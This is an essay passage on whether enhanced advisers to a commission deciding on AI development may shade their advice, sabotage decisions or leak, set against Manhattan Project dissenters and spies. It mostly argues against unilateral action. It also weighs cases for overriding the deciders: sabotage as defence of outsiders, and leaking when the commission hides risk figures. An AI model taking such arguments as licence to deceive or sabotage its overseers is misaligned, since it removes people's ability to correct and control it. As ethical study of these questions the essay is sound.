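Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, breaks the argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, into three claims: some political decisions are better than others, some people know better than others which those are, and their knowledge entitles them to rule. Estlund accepts the first two and rejects the third, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors usually know more about an illness than their patients do, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

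The right to rule has two parts, authority and legitimacy. Authority is the moral power to create duties for people by commanding them. Legitimacy is the moral permission to issue and enforce commands, and it comes from the process that produced those commands. An adviser doesn't gain either just by knowing the right answer.

*Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund's contribution to a Cato Unbound exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, applies the third claim to religion. If whoever knows best may make and enforce the law, then Catholics may rule everyone else as long as Catholicism is true. If they were powerful enough, they would have to convince only themselves that it was. The same argument can be made about economists or enhanced advisers.

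Caplan answered on Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" is still a better reason than "because there are more of us". Estlund's case rests instead on the principle that nobody has authority or legitimate power over others without a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept. A false view can still be qualified. The principle excludes only views whose objections carry no moral weight, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule the others. Estlund doubts that any group's claim to be wiser than its fellow citizens could pass this test, because some reasonable person will always have grounds to question it. Shaded advice fails the test outright, because the adviser cannot justify it to the people it deceives. Sidgwick's secret exceptions have the same problem.

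A test could show that enhanced people reason better, but political decisions also need moral judgment. Estlund argues that it would not be unreasonable to suspect that educated people share some unnoticed trait that distorts their moral views more than their education improves them. He does not say whether there is good reason to suspect this. People could reasonably suspect the same of enhanced people. In *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues argue that some enhancements could make people better citizens, but they also consider the fear that unequal access would create an elite skilled at politics and inclined to use that skill for its own benefit. Under Estlund's requirement, the fear only has to be reasonable, and it is hard to call it unreasonable when nobody has any experience of enhanced advisers.

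Mulligan objects that this test would rule out democracy too, along with every other plausible form of government, since reasonable people also disagree about whether majorities decide well. Estlund replies that a voter who loses one vote may win the next, whereas unequal voting rights put some people formally and permanently under the rule of others, which needs extra justification. This reply works better for an electorate than for a commission, because five commissioners also rule over people who did not choose them. The commissioners can say that governments appointed them and can replace them, although this claim is weaker where a government does not answer to its own people. The advisers cannot make this claim, because nobody appointed them to decide.

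Estlund uses the jury to explain why anyone should obey a wrong decision. After a fair trial, a jailer who is sure that a convicted prisoner is innocent may not unlock the cell. Verdicts bind people partly because trials are fairly good at finding the truth, but they do not stop binding whenever a jury errs. If they did, everyone could act on their own opinion of the case and the trial would settle nothing. An adviser who sabotages a system after a fair hearing is like a jailer who opens the cell.

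This takes only modest accuracy. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, requires a procedure to do better than chance and better than any other procedure acceptable to all qualified views. Suppose one in five of the schemes that reach the commission is safe, and the commission approves 60% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. An approved scheme then has a 60% chance of being safe, compared with 20% for one picked at random. This is much better than chance, but four in ten approved schemes would be disastrous. People could have a duty to obey such a commission even if leaving it in charge would be very unwise.

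In one of Estlund's examples, expertise does help to create authority. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. It would be wrong for Joe to refuse to accept her direction, partly because of her training, and Estlund argues that he would still be bound by her orders if he wrongly refused. If she sends him for bandages when it would be wiser to secure fresh water, he should still fetch the bandages unless the stakes are especially high.

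An enhanced adviser would have a weaker claim than the flight attendant to authority in an emergency. The flight attendant has a publicly recognised role and no rival, whereas the adviser accepted a post under the commission. Such authority also creates only a duty to obey. Estlund says it does not permit the person in charge to coerce someone who refuses, so it would not permit sabotage either.

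### Whether the deciders would do better to obey

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz has a theory that seems more favorable to the adviser. Its central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is legitimate only if people act better on the reasons they already have by trying to follow its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well, but has no opinion about slides, does better to follow the board.

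The commissioners already have strong reasons not to release a fatal system. If each of five commissioners is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Following an adviser who is right 95% of the time would roughly halve their error rate, so the thesis seems to imply that they should obey.

Raz adds an independence condition, which requires that acting correctly on the matter in question be better than deciding for oneself. An expert matchmaker might choose better spouses than people choose for themselves, but few people would accept a duty to marry the matchmaker's choice. The adviser therefore has a stronger claim to decide whether a proof is valid than whether a society should accept a 2% risk of extinction in return for medical cures. Placani objects that people may have no common scale for weighing better conduct against deciding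 for themselves, and may be unable to tell whether an authority improves their conduct.

People must also be able to judge reliably whether an authority meets these conditions. An adviser's good record on settled questions may not carry over to unsettled ones, so the adviser could satisfy the normal justification thesis without the commission being able to know it.

*Authority and Expertise* adds another limit that does not rely on Estlund's acceptability requirement. An expert's authority makes up for the unreliability of the people who obey, so it fails if obeying leaves them with much the same problem. Commissioners who cannot tell a sound scheme from a bad one may be just as unable to tell honest advice from shaded advice. If shaded directives always led to the wrong answer, the commissioners would do better on their own once the adviser in the example shaded only about 6% of them.

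Some critics think the thesis is the wrong test for governments. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that it misses what makes a democratic authority legitimate, and *The Limits of Razian Authority* takes seriously the charge that it would let a rational, expert dictator qualify. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, considers the related criticism that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, perhaps through consent or community membership.

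Even an adviser who met all of Raz's conditions would gain only a claim that the commissioners should follow the adviser's directives. That claim does not cover sabotage, because a saboteur issues no directives. Nor does it cover shading advice, because the commissioners do not know there is anything to obey and still believe they are weighing the reasons themselves.

### Brennan's case against incompetent deciders

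An adviser can turn Estlund's question around and ask what makes the commissioners boss if they do not understand what they are deciding. Brennan (2011) makes this argument about voters in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*. He imagines three juries that convict a defendant: one ignored the evidence, one relied on bizarre conspiracy theories, and one convicted the defendant for being Muslim. He argues that none of these verdicts binds the defendant, even if it happens to be correct. Brennan draws a competence principle from this. It is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people, or made in an incompetent or unreasonable way.

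Brennan thinks elections often violate this principle, because voters impose rulers on children, resident foreigners and better-informed citizens. He suggests limiting the vote to people who can show some competence, perhaps by passing an exam. He says this avoids the expert/boss fallacy because it disqualifies incompetent people from power without claiming that competence entitles anyone to it.

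Brennan accepts Estlund's acceptability requirement and admits that reasonable people would dispute any voter exam. He concludes only that restricted voting would be less unjust than universal voting. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* agrees that voters need more competence when more is at stake, but defends universal voting because excluding some voters cannot guarantee a competent decision. It proposes making voters' task easier by requiring political parties to be sound. A commission could similarly ask its advisers to screen out hopeless schemes. The advisers would need to tell the commission what they had rejected and why, because otherwise the screening would become another way to slant their advice.

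Other critics say that a right to a competent jury is practical but a right to a competent electorate is not, because a competent electorate would cost far more to secure. A commission is more like a jury in this respect, since governments can afford to train and test five people. Brennan's principle therefore applies more strongly to a commission than to a general election.

The competence principle is about how people decide, not whether they get the answer right. A commission that ignored the test results would violate it, but one that studied them, questioned its advisers and outside experts, and still made a mistake might not. The principle is harder to apply when the question is beyond every unenhanced person, since a careful amateur is still not a competent surgeon. It may then disqualify the commission, but it doesn't give anyone else the right to decide.

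If the commission's decision is void, the halt on AI development still stands, whether the decision was an approval or a refusal. Brennan's argument therefore doesn't help an adviser who wants to build a forbidden system. An adviser who wants to stop a system can at least say that nobody validly permitted it. But that doesn't entitle the adviser to act alone, just as a jury's bad behavior doesn't entitle the jailer to overturn its verdict, which is a court's job.

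### The liberties of the unenhanced

The philosopher Daniel Wikler has asked whether enhancement might threaten unenhanced people's liberties as well as their power to decide. Societies already restrict the financial and medical decisions of some people with severe cognitive impairments, and justify this as protecting them from their own mistakes. Wikler argues that if this is acceptable, a cognitively enhanced majority could justify treating unenhanced people the same way.

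Ordinary adults may keep the right to decide because they are competent enough, even if others are cleverer. But Wikler argues that how much competence is enough depends on the society. Someone with a mild intellectual disability might manage well on a farm but not in a large modern city. An enhanced majority might create contracts, medical choices and financial products that only enhanced people could handle, and it is not clear that everyone else would have a right to a simpler world.

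In 2023 Michael Gentzel defended the unenhanced using classical liberalism, the tradition that gives adults wide freedom to run their own lives.

1. Classical liberalism lets cognitively competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent people for those people's own good.
2. It does not let cognitively enhanced people do the same to cognitively normal people.
3. An enhanced majority therefore cannot justify restricting normal people's liberties by pointing to how society now treats the incompetent.

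Wikler and Gentzel can agree on the first premise, so their dispute is about the second. The second premise is plausible if competence means being able enough to understand and make one's own choices. Good drivers do not become incompetent because racing drivers exist, but they might if everyone else started driving at racing speed, which is Wikler's point about complexity. To hold on to the second premise, a liberal may have to say that enhanced people must keep society manageable for everyone else or help those who cannot keep up. A critic who rejects classical liberalism can reject the conclusion anyway.

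Neither argument fully fits the commission. Gentzel defends people's freedom to run their own lives, but commissioners also make decisions that could kill strangers, which nobody has a liberal right to do. Wikler imagines an enhanced majority, but the first enhanced advisers would be a few people in a society built by everyone else. They could still produce the effect Wikler describes within one institution. If they wrote every report and safety rule in terms that only they understood, they would help make the commissioners incompetent, and could then cite that incompetence as a reason to overrule them. A commission should therefore insist on explanations it can follow, even when writing them slows the advisers down.

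### The right to be wrong

Democracies already expect experts with enormous power to obey people who know less. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) identifies the civilians' right to be wrong as the main norm of civil–military relations in a democracy. Generals may warn that a lawful plan will fail, but they must carry it out if the elected leaders insist. Feaver acknowledges that this norm strains military professionalism.

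President George W. Bush's decision in late 2006 to send more troops to Iraq, known as the surge, shows how the norm can work. Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, reports that key commanders recommended against it. "Professional supremacists" want civilians to give the military an adequate voice and not to micromanage wars. They would have had Bush follow the commanders, and there would have been no surge. "Civilian supremacists" want well-informed civilians to direct the key decisions even when the military disagrees. Feaver argues that strictly following the civilian supremacists' advice might have provoked a revolt of the generals and destroyed political support for the plan. Bush mixed the two approaches, which Feaver thinks worked better than either would have alone. Feaver served on Bush's National Security Council staff at the time, and his judgment rests on a single decision.

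A commission would face a similar problem. It may have the right to overrule its advisers, but it needs their skills, and they could all threaten to resign. It would be wise to consult them seriously even when it is entitled to ignore them. Commissioners and civilian leaders also have to consider questions that expertise does not settle, such as how many lives an aim is worth.

The differences mostly weaken the commission's position. Voters can remove a government that loses a war, and its successor can change the policy. The right to be wrong is much easier to accept when somebody will be left to correct the error. A civilian leader can also usually follow a general's reasons, while a commissioner may have no idea why an adviser expects a scheme to fail. And voters choose civilian leaders directly or through a parliament, whereas governments would appoint the commissioners. On the other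 hand, civilian control exists partly because people fear that those with overwhelming power will use it to govern, and a group much more intelligent than everyone else would raise the same fear.

### When the error would kill outsiders

Suppose twenty governments appoint the commission, and the system it is about to approve would also kill people in countries that never accepted its authority. These people are like the children and resident foreigners in Brennan's argument, except that the decision would kill them.

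Estlund does not think their lack of consent settles the matter, since most people have never consented to their own government either. But he accepts that some decisions have no authority, such as a law to punish criminals by boiling them in oil, however democratic the vote. Anyone can see what is wrong with that law, whereas the commissioners sincerely believe that the system is safe. Their approval resembles a mistaken verdict if sincerity and fair procedure are what matter, but it is far worse than the law if the result matters.

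In Estlund's flight attendant example, Joe may disobey the attendant if her error is grave enough, which suggests that the result does matter. An adviser who is right about the system therefore probably has no duty to help build it. Estlund's jailer also seems less clearly bound to obey if the innocent prisoner is to be executed in the morning.

Freedom to refuse does not include permission to sabotage, but a saboteur can claim to be defending others, which requires no authority over them. Most people accept that anyone may defend others from a lethal danger if it is real and nothing milder would work. Somebody who knocks a poisoned drink out of a stranger's hand, for example, is not claiming to be the stranger's boss. Estlund's question does not defeat this argument, because the adviser in this case is right about the danger. A critic has to show that a milder step remains or return to the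 earlier objections, such as how seldom an adviser can be sure enough of being right.

One such step is to warn the outsiders' governments. Those governments never agreed to the commission's rules on secrecy, and their people have a strong claim to know about a danger to their lives. The warning might require a leak, but it would let the people at risk speak for themselves. An adviser who secretly builds a forbidden system cannot use the argument from defence as easily, because building it exposes the same outsiders to a risk they have had no chance to refuse.

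### When the deciders have hidden the facts

In the second case, the commission's own tests suggest a 10% chance of catastrophe, but it tells the governments that appointed it that the chance is 1%. The governments let the approval go ahead because they believe the lower figure.

Here the commission has weakened its right to decide. People have much less reason to obey a verdict if the prosecutor hid evidence from the jury. On Raz's theory, authorities should act mainly on reasons that already apply to the people they direct, and the commission's wish to protect its reputation is not one of those. Feaver's norm does not support the commission either. Elected civilians can claim a right to be wrong because voters can hold them to account, but the commission has prevented the governments from holding it to account.

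But the right to decide goes back to the governments, not to the adviser, and they can decide properly once they have the true figure. The adviser should therefore give it to them, and has a case for going to parliaments or the public if the governments helped to hide it. Even if this breaks a confidentiality rule, it returns the main decision to people entitled to make it. Sabotage would take that decision away from them again, as hiding the figure did.

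Some secrecy is legitimate. The governments may have agreed in advance to let the commission withhold technical details that could help somebody build a dangerous system. But they would hardly have agreed to let it misstate the risk, since they need an accurate estimate of it to judge whether the commission is doing its job.

Outsiders could also check the adviser's complaint without being enhanced, because they would only have to compare the test report with what the commission told the governments. In the first case, they would have to judge the alignment scheme itself. An adviser who believes both that a system is fatal and that the commission has lied about it will usually have better evidence for the lie. The same comparison could expose the adviser, because someone who believes the risk is 10% and reports 40% has misled the commission as the commission misled the governments.

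## Atomic scientists who disagreed with their governments

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs were in a position much like an enhanced adviser's. During the Second World War they worked in secret for the American and British governments on the Manhattan Project, and by 1944 they understood a danger that hardly anyone else had heard of. Several feared that their governments were about to start a nuclear arms race, but they had no right to decide what to do about it. Some argued with the deciders, one resigned, and a few gave the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union.

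### Bohr's appeal to Roosevelt and Churchill

Niels Bohr, a Danish Nobel laureate, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned about the Allied atomic bomb project when he reached England. He expected the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union to collapse and other countries to find bombs easier to build than the Americans had. He wanted the American and British governments to approach the Soviet government before the bomb was ready, because a later approach would look like a threat. He eventually wanted an "open world", in which every country would know about the others' military preparations.

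In *Open Letter to the United Nations*, Bohr (1950) quoted the memorandum he had written for President Roosevelt in July 1944. In it, he warned that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh the bomb's temporary advantage, but conceded that "the responsible statesmen alone" could judge what was politically possible.

Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, later described Bohr's campaign in The New York Review of Books. Bohr first won over Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Britain's atomic work, and with Anderson's agreement raised the matter in America with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice. Frankfurter put the idea to Roosevelt and brought back some encouragement. Bohr's meeting with Churchill went badly. Churchill and his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, bickered, and Bohr could hardly get a word in. In August 1944 Bohr had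 a long talk with Roosevelt and came away very hopeful.

A month later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and rejected a suggestion that they tell the world about the bomb. Bohr had proposed something different, a private approach to Stalin, with a public announcement only after the two sides had reached an understanding. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Atomic Archive, 1944) records that the two leaders also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Within days Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, whether Bohr was trustworthy and how Frankfurter knew about the project. In *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), Bush vouched for Bohr but mistook his plan for nearly its opposite. He believed Bohr wanted to use the bomb as a threat against Germany and let Britain and America keep the peace by themselves.

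Bohr never regained his access to Roosevelt. He wrote another memorandum in March 1945, but Roosevelt died in April, and Oppenheimer did not know whether the president had read it. Bohr kept making his case privately to American officials until 1948 and did not publish it until 1950.

Bohr also had an easy way to contact the Soviet government himself. In April 1944 the Soviet embassy in London told him of a letter from Peter Kapitza, a physicist he knew well, inviting him to work in Russia. Bohr concluded that the Russians were interested in practical nuclear problems, and sent a friendly reply that gave nothing away.

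### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected later and more formally. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, concluded on 1 June 1945 that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, a physicist who advised the committee, briefed the Chicago staff the next day, so they knew roughly what the deciders intended and had a recognised way to reply.

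Seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, finished their reply on 11 June. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) said they belonged to a small group who knew of a grave danger that the rest of mankind did not, though they claimed no authority on national policy. They argued that secrecy could protect America's lead for only a few years, since scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics. They also argued that if America used the bomb without warning, other countries would not trust a later American proposal to ban it. They recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If international control was hopeless, they thought even a demonstration might be unwise, because it would start an arms race sooner.

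Franck took the report to Washington. The project's authorities were so angry that a military censor inked out one sentence and altered others. A panel of four physicists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, told the Interim Committee that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The panel did recommend talking to the allies before using the bomb, and the committee agreed. But at the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman only remarked to Stalin that America had a powerful new weapon.

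Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped persuade Roosevelt to take an interest in atomic weapons in 1939, was one of the seven. He had already taken a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but failed to persuade him. On 17 July he and 69 others at the laboratory petitioned Truman. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) accepted that America might be forced to use the bomb if Japan refused to surrender, but asked Truman to consider his moral responsibility before using it. Szilard sent the petition through the project's own channels, and Truman seems not to have seen it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

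Even after these defeats, Szilard asked for permission. After the war he wanted to send Stalin a letter about US-Soviet relations. In papers held by the UC San Diego Library, he says he would send it only if doing so were "in every respect proper", and through a suitable intermediary.

### Rotblat's resignation

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thought this a betrayal of an ally whose soldiers were dying in their thousands. Bohr told him that he foresaw an arms race. Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he asked to leave.

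The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could easily disprove the accusation. The officer admitted the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

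Rotblat's departure did not slow the project, and his colleagues could not learn from it because they never heard why he resigned. He said many others had also joined because of Germany. Some of them stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some because they thought it might save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers.

Rotblat told this story publicly only in 1985, and it may oversimplify why he left. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British partly pushed Rotblat out. They were in a dispute with Groves over French scientists who wanted to go home, and removing non-British scientists from their team simplified the dispute. Rotblat also stayed for about eight months after hearing Groves's remark, so the news about Germany probably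 influenced his decision more than the remark did.

### What Hall and Fuchs did

Theodore Hall arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, aged 18, and worked on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core. He knew a lot about the weapon but almost nothing about the government's plans for it. In a 1997 statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Theodore Hall; Gave Secrets to Soviets* (1999), Hall said he had worried about "an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war. He feared that a depression might bring a fascist government to power, as The Independent's *Obituary* explains, and that such a government might use the bomb to dominate the world.

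Hall is not known to have raised this with any official. In October 1944, around his nineteenth birthday, he went to New York on leave and looked for a Soviet contact, with help from his Harvard roommate Saville Sax. He said in 1997 that he had planned only "a brief encounter" to tell the Soviets that the project existed. But at that first meeting he handed over a report on the laboratory and the basic science of the bomb. A book by the journalists Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel says he gave Sax a description of implosion later that year and passed on more details twice in 1945, according to the Associated Press' *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Theodore Hall* says that he continued after the war, supplying information about research on the hydrogen bomb.

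American codebreakers later found Hall's name in Soviet telegrams, and the FBI questioned him in 1951 but never charged him. He became a successful biophysicist in Cambridge, England.

Klaus Fuchs was an older and more committed spy than Hall. A German Communist, he had fled to Britain in 1933 and joined its atomic project during the war. He volunteered his services to the Soviet Union in 1942, according to The National Archives, and worked at Los Alamos from 1944. In his confession of January 1950, he said he had started with "complete confidence in Russian policy" and believed that the Western Allies were deliberately letting Russia and Germany fight to the death. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994), by the federation's president, Jeremy Stone, quotes these passages and adds that Fuchs turned down an offer of $1,500. Fuchs was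 moved more by trust in the Soviet government than by Hall's fear of a monopoly.

Fuchs too had planned to do much less than he did. In the extract from his confession in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he says he first meant only to tell the Russians that work on a bomb was under way. They asked for more, and he agreed. He said the worst thing he had done was to give them the principle of the plutonium bomb. He later had doubts and held some information back, but he kept meeting his contacts until early 1949. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison on his confession alone. He served nine and then moved to East Germany.

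Both men therefore committed a larger breach than they had imagined. Foreign intelligence officers who receive a leak want more, and a leaker who has already committed a serious crime is in a poor position to refuse. But leakers can stop. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, gave Soviet agents uranium samples and reports from the project's Canadian branch. He skipped his later meetings because he thought that official releases and the prospect of international control had made secret contacts inappropriate, but he still received a ten-year sentence.

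### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Historians commonly estimate that Fuchs's information brought the test forward by one or two years. Stone estimates that all the scientists who spied brought it forward by about two years in total. Albright and Kunstel put the combined effect of Hall and Fuchs at two to five years, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*. Hall and Fuchs did not know about each other, so the Soviets could check each man's reports against a separate source, which made both more useful.

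Nobody can know how long the Soviet programme would have taken without spies. It had able physicists, and a correct blueprint saves time only if the delay comes from a shortage of ideas rather than of uranium or factories. Franck and colleagues had predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union took four with a great deal of stolen help, so they probably slightly underestimated how long the monopoly would have lasted without spying. Their forecast was still far better than that of many American leaders, who, Rotblat recalls in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*, had expected the Soviets to need decades.

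If the spies saved one or two years, the Soviet test would otherwise have come in 1950 or 1951. By Albright and Kunstel's higher figure, it might have come as late as 1954. Either way, any good or harm the spies did by ending the monopoly early depends only on what would have happened in those few years.

### Did ending the monopoly make the world safer?

The Nation argues that Ted Hall's leak of atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union helped prevent a nuclear attack. In the late 1940s, American planners prepared for a surprise attack on the Soviet Union with the hundreds of bombs they expected to have by 1951. According to the article, the early Soviet test thwarted those plans, and without it the United States might well have attacked to protect its monopoly. The article gives Hall some of the credit for the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

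The long peace is weak evidence for this. The Soviet Union would have had the bomb by the mid-1950s on any of these estimates, so there would have been two nuclear powers for most of the years since anyway. Military staffs also draw up plans for wars their governments never mean to start. The United States had a monopoly for four years, and Stone observes that the country was not inclined to exploit it through risky expansion, let alone a preventive war. The argument also depends on the higher estimates. If the planned attack needed the arsenal of 1951 and the Soviets would have tested a bomb by then without spies, Hall and Fuchs prevented very little.

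The Korean War can be used to argue both for and against Hall. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South early in 1950, a few months after the Soviet test. The bomb may have made him bolder, though the Communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea probably mattered too. If the bomb did embolden him, then giving it to the Soviet Union even one year sooner helped to bring about a war that killed millions. A defender of Hall can reply that Truman might have used the bomb in Korea if the Soviet Union had had none. When Chinese troops drove the Americans back that winter, he said publicly that using it was under consideration. No one knows whether the Soviet bomb did more to embolden Stalin or to restrain Truman.

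Fuchs had wanted to help the Soviet Union, but his exposure did further harm by giving its rival a reason to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, trace how it helped persuade Truman to order an all-out programme in March 1950, partly because people believed Fuchs had given the Soviets the bomb's secret. In fact he knew only an early design, which American scientists soon found would not work. The physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952 that this design would have led the Soviets to the same failure.

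The breach also harmed other people. The British authorities placed several of Fuchs's colleagues under long surveillance, which damaged some of their careers. *What's the context?* (2020), by British government historians, notes that Senator Joseph McCarthy exploited the spy headlines in his campaign against supposed Communists. In Washington, the civilians who had taken over atomic energy were trying to loosen its secrecy rules, and Wellerstein lists the Fuchs case among the shocks that defeated their effort. Bohr had wanted more openness between countries, and the spies made it harder to achieve.

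The spying may have hampered Bohr's plan in another way. An offer to share information builds trust mainly if the other side doesn't already have it. Stalin's government had been receiving reports on the project for years, and it knew that its allies were hiding the bomb from it. Bohr's approach might have failed anyway, since even he thought that an open world was out of character for the Soviet Union.

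Hall could not have foreseen the Korean War, the hydrogen bomb decision or the arms race. According to The Nation, he had expected a nuclear standoff to lead to a ban on the bomb. The American depression he feared never came. But people already knew a good deal about Stalin's government in 1944. Stalin had held show trials of his old comrades and made a pact with Hitler, and in the 1930s his government had refused to let Kapitza return to his laboratory in Cambridge. Bohr and Rotblat used this kind of knowledge to judge the Soviet state.

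Hall and Fuchs also gave the bomb to a government whose scientists had much less freedom to object. When Kapitza asked Stalin in 1945 to release him from atomic work, he lost all his posts and spent seven years effectively under house arrest. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled that having a labour camp nearby encouraged people to work hard. An adviser who distrusts the deciders should ask whether the people who will decide instead are any better.

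The Independent quotes Hall as saying that he had been "immature, inexperienced and far too sure of" himself, that he could easily have been wrong, and that he had been mistaken about the Soviet state. He still thought his younger self had been essentially right. But even if his act made the world safer, he had little evidence in 1944 that it would, and an adviser deciding whether to act cannot rely on an outcome that is still unknown.

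### Why some spied and others didn't

| Scientist | Age when he acted | Official routes tried first | What he did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr | 58 | – | Lobbied two heads of government |
| Franck | 62 | – | Sent a report to the Interim Committee |
| Szilard | 47 | A memorandum to Byrnes and the Franck Report | Petitioned the president |
| Rotblat | 36 | None known | Resigned |
| Hall | 19 | None known | Passed secrets |
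| Fuchs | About 30 | None known | Passed secrets |

Hall blamed his youth, and it probably made him surer of himself. But Fuchs was about 30 when he volunteered, and Nunn May was in his thirties. Roy Glauber, another teenager, roomed with Hall at Harvard and went to Los Alamos with him, but is not known to have spied. Younger scientists also tended to have less standing. Unlike Bohr, a 19-year-old laboratory assistant could not get an appointment with the president, so some of what looks like youthful recklessness may have come from not having anyone in authority to talk to.

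Hall's friends did not stop him either. Sax helped him. Hall told Glauber about meeting a Soviet agent, and in 1966 Glauber was still denying to the FBI that he knew anything about it. A commission should not assume that enhanced advisers who grew up together will report one another.

Political belief better distinguishes those who spied from those who didn't. Fuchs was a Communist, Hall had moved in circles sympathetic to Communism, and David Greenglass, a technician who also passed secrets from Los Alamos, thought the Soviet leaders were geniuses who used force only "with pain in their hearts". Bohr feared an arms race as much as Hall did, but he knew how little the Soviet leaders valued the truth, and he wanted safeguards before anyone shared details. Hall's plan made sense only if the Soviet government could be trusted with the bomb, and his politics made that easier to believe. But political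 belief alone did not make someone a spy. Philip Morrison and Oppenheimer's brother Frank had both belonged to the Communist Party and worked on the project, and neither is known to have spied.

Secrecy made matters worse. The Americans and British were hiding the bomb from an ally, which was much of what the scientists objected to. Secrecy also kept Hall from testing his fears on people who knew more about politics. Bohr had discussed the same danger with Roosevelt only two months before Hall's trip to New York, but Hall probably had no idea. If he had known that somebody better placed was already working on the problem, he might have waited. He might also have learned that Roosevelt and Churchill had rejected Bohr's idea, and become more certain that he had to act. As it was, he acted on a guess about what the deciders were doing. Given the unilateralist's curse, one would also expect a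 few leaks from a project where so many people held secrets and could not compare their views.

The dates rule out the failure of official routes as the cause of the espionage. Fuchs began in 1942, before Bohr had heard of the project. Hall began in October 1944, eight months before the Franck Report. Bohr, Franck and Szilard, whose official appeals did fail, kept the secret. Better channels might still have helped with someone like Hall, who had a specific worry that an informed person could have discussed with him. They would have helped much less with Fuchs, who did not regard the British and American governments as the rightful deciders.

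The authorities were also watching the wrong people. In the autumn of 1944 they were making enquiries about Bohr, who had taken his views to the president in person, and compiling a file of false information on Rotblat, who was about to ask permission to leave. By then Fuchs had been a Soviet agent for two years, and Hall was just becoming one. Arguing with the deciders draws attention, so a spy has good reason to seem content. A commission that treats dissent as a sign of disloyalty may therefore harass its most honest advisers and miss the ones who are deceiving it.

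### The limits of a few known cases

These men are not a random sample of the project's scientists. Codebreakers exposed Hall and led investigators to Fuchs, and better-hidden spies may have escaped detection. Klehr and Haynes, in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, describe Clarence Hiskey, a project chemist whom the authorities identified as a spy but never prosecuted. Another Los Alamos spy came to light only decades later, according to the CIA's *Project SOLO and Seborers*. The same article concludes that Soviet intelligence invented "Perseus" to protect Hall. Stone quotes this supposed American physicist at length on the need to prevent a nuclear holocaust.

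Nobody can calculate how often worried scientists turn to spying, because nobody knows how many were worried. Some may have considered spying and decided against it, and others may have shared Bohr's fears and told no one. Bohr's views survive in memoranda from the time, but Hall and Rotblat explained their motives four or five decades later, and Fuchs explained his to an interrogator. People who explain themselves decades later or under interrogation tend to make their motives sound better than they were.

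The cases also provide little evidence about shaded advice, which leaves fewer traces than a stolen document. Stone accuses Edward Teller, the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, of exaggerating for decades to manipulate policy-makers. Bethe reported that colleagues at Los Alamos blamed Teller for leading the country into the programme with calculations he must have known were very incomplete. But Teller was an enthusiast and may have believed his own optimistic figures.

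The German physicists are harder still to judge. Stone, relying on a book by Thomas Powers, credits them with quietly persuading Hitler's officials that building a bomb would be too big, slow and uncertain. Many historians think that the physicists honestly misjudged the task and claimed a moral motive afterwards. The officials would have heard much the same advice either way, and because they could not check the physics, they could not tell whether their advisers were deceiving them.

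## Government advisers who went public, and official channels for dissent

The atomic scientists worked on a secret project that very few elected politicians knew about. Later government advisers could take a disagreement to a legislature or a newspaper, and a few did. Others broke a rule in an emergency or used their employer's procedure for dissent.

### Garwin and the supersonic airliner

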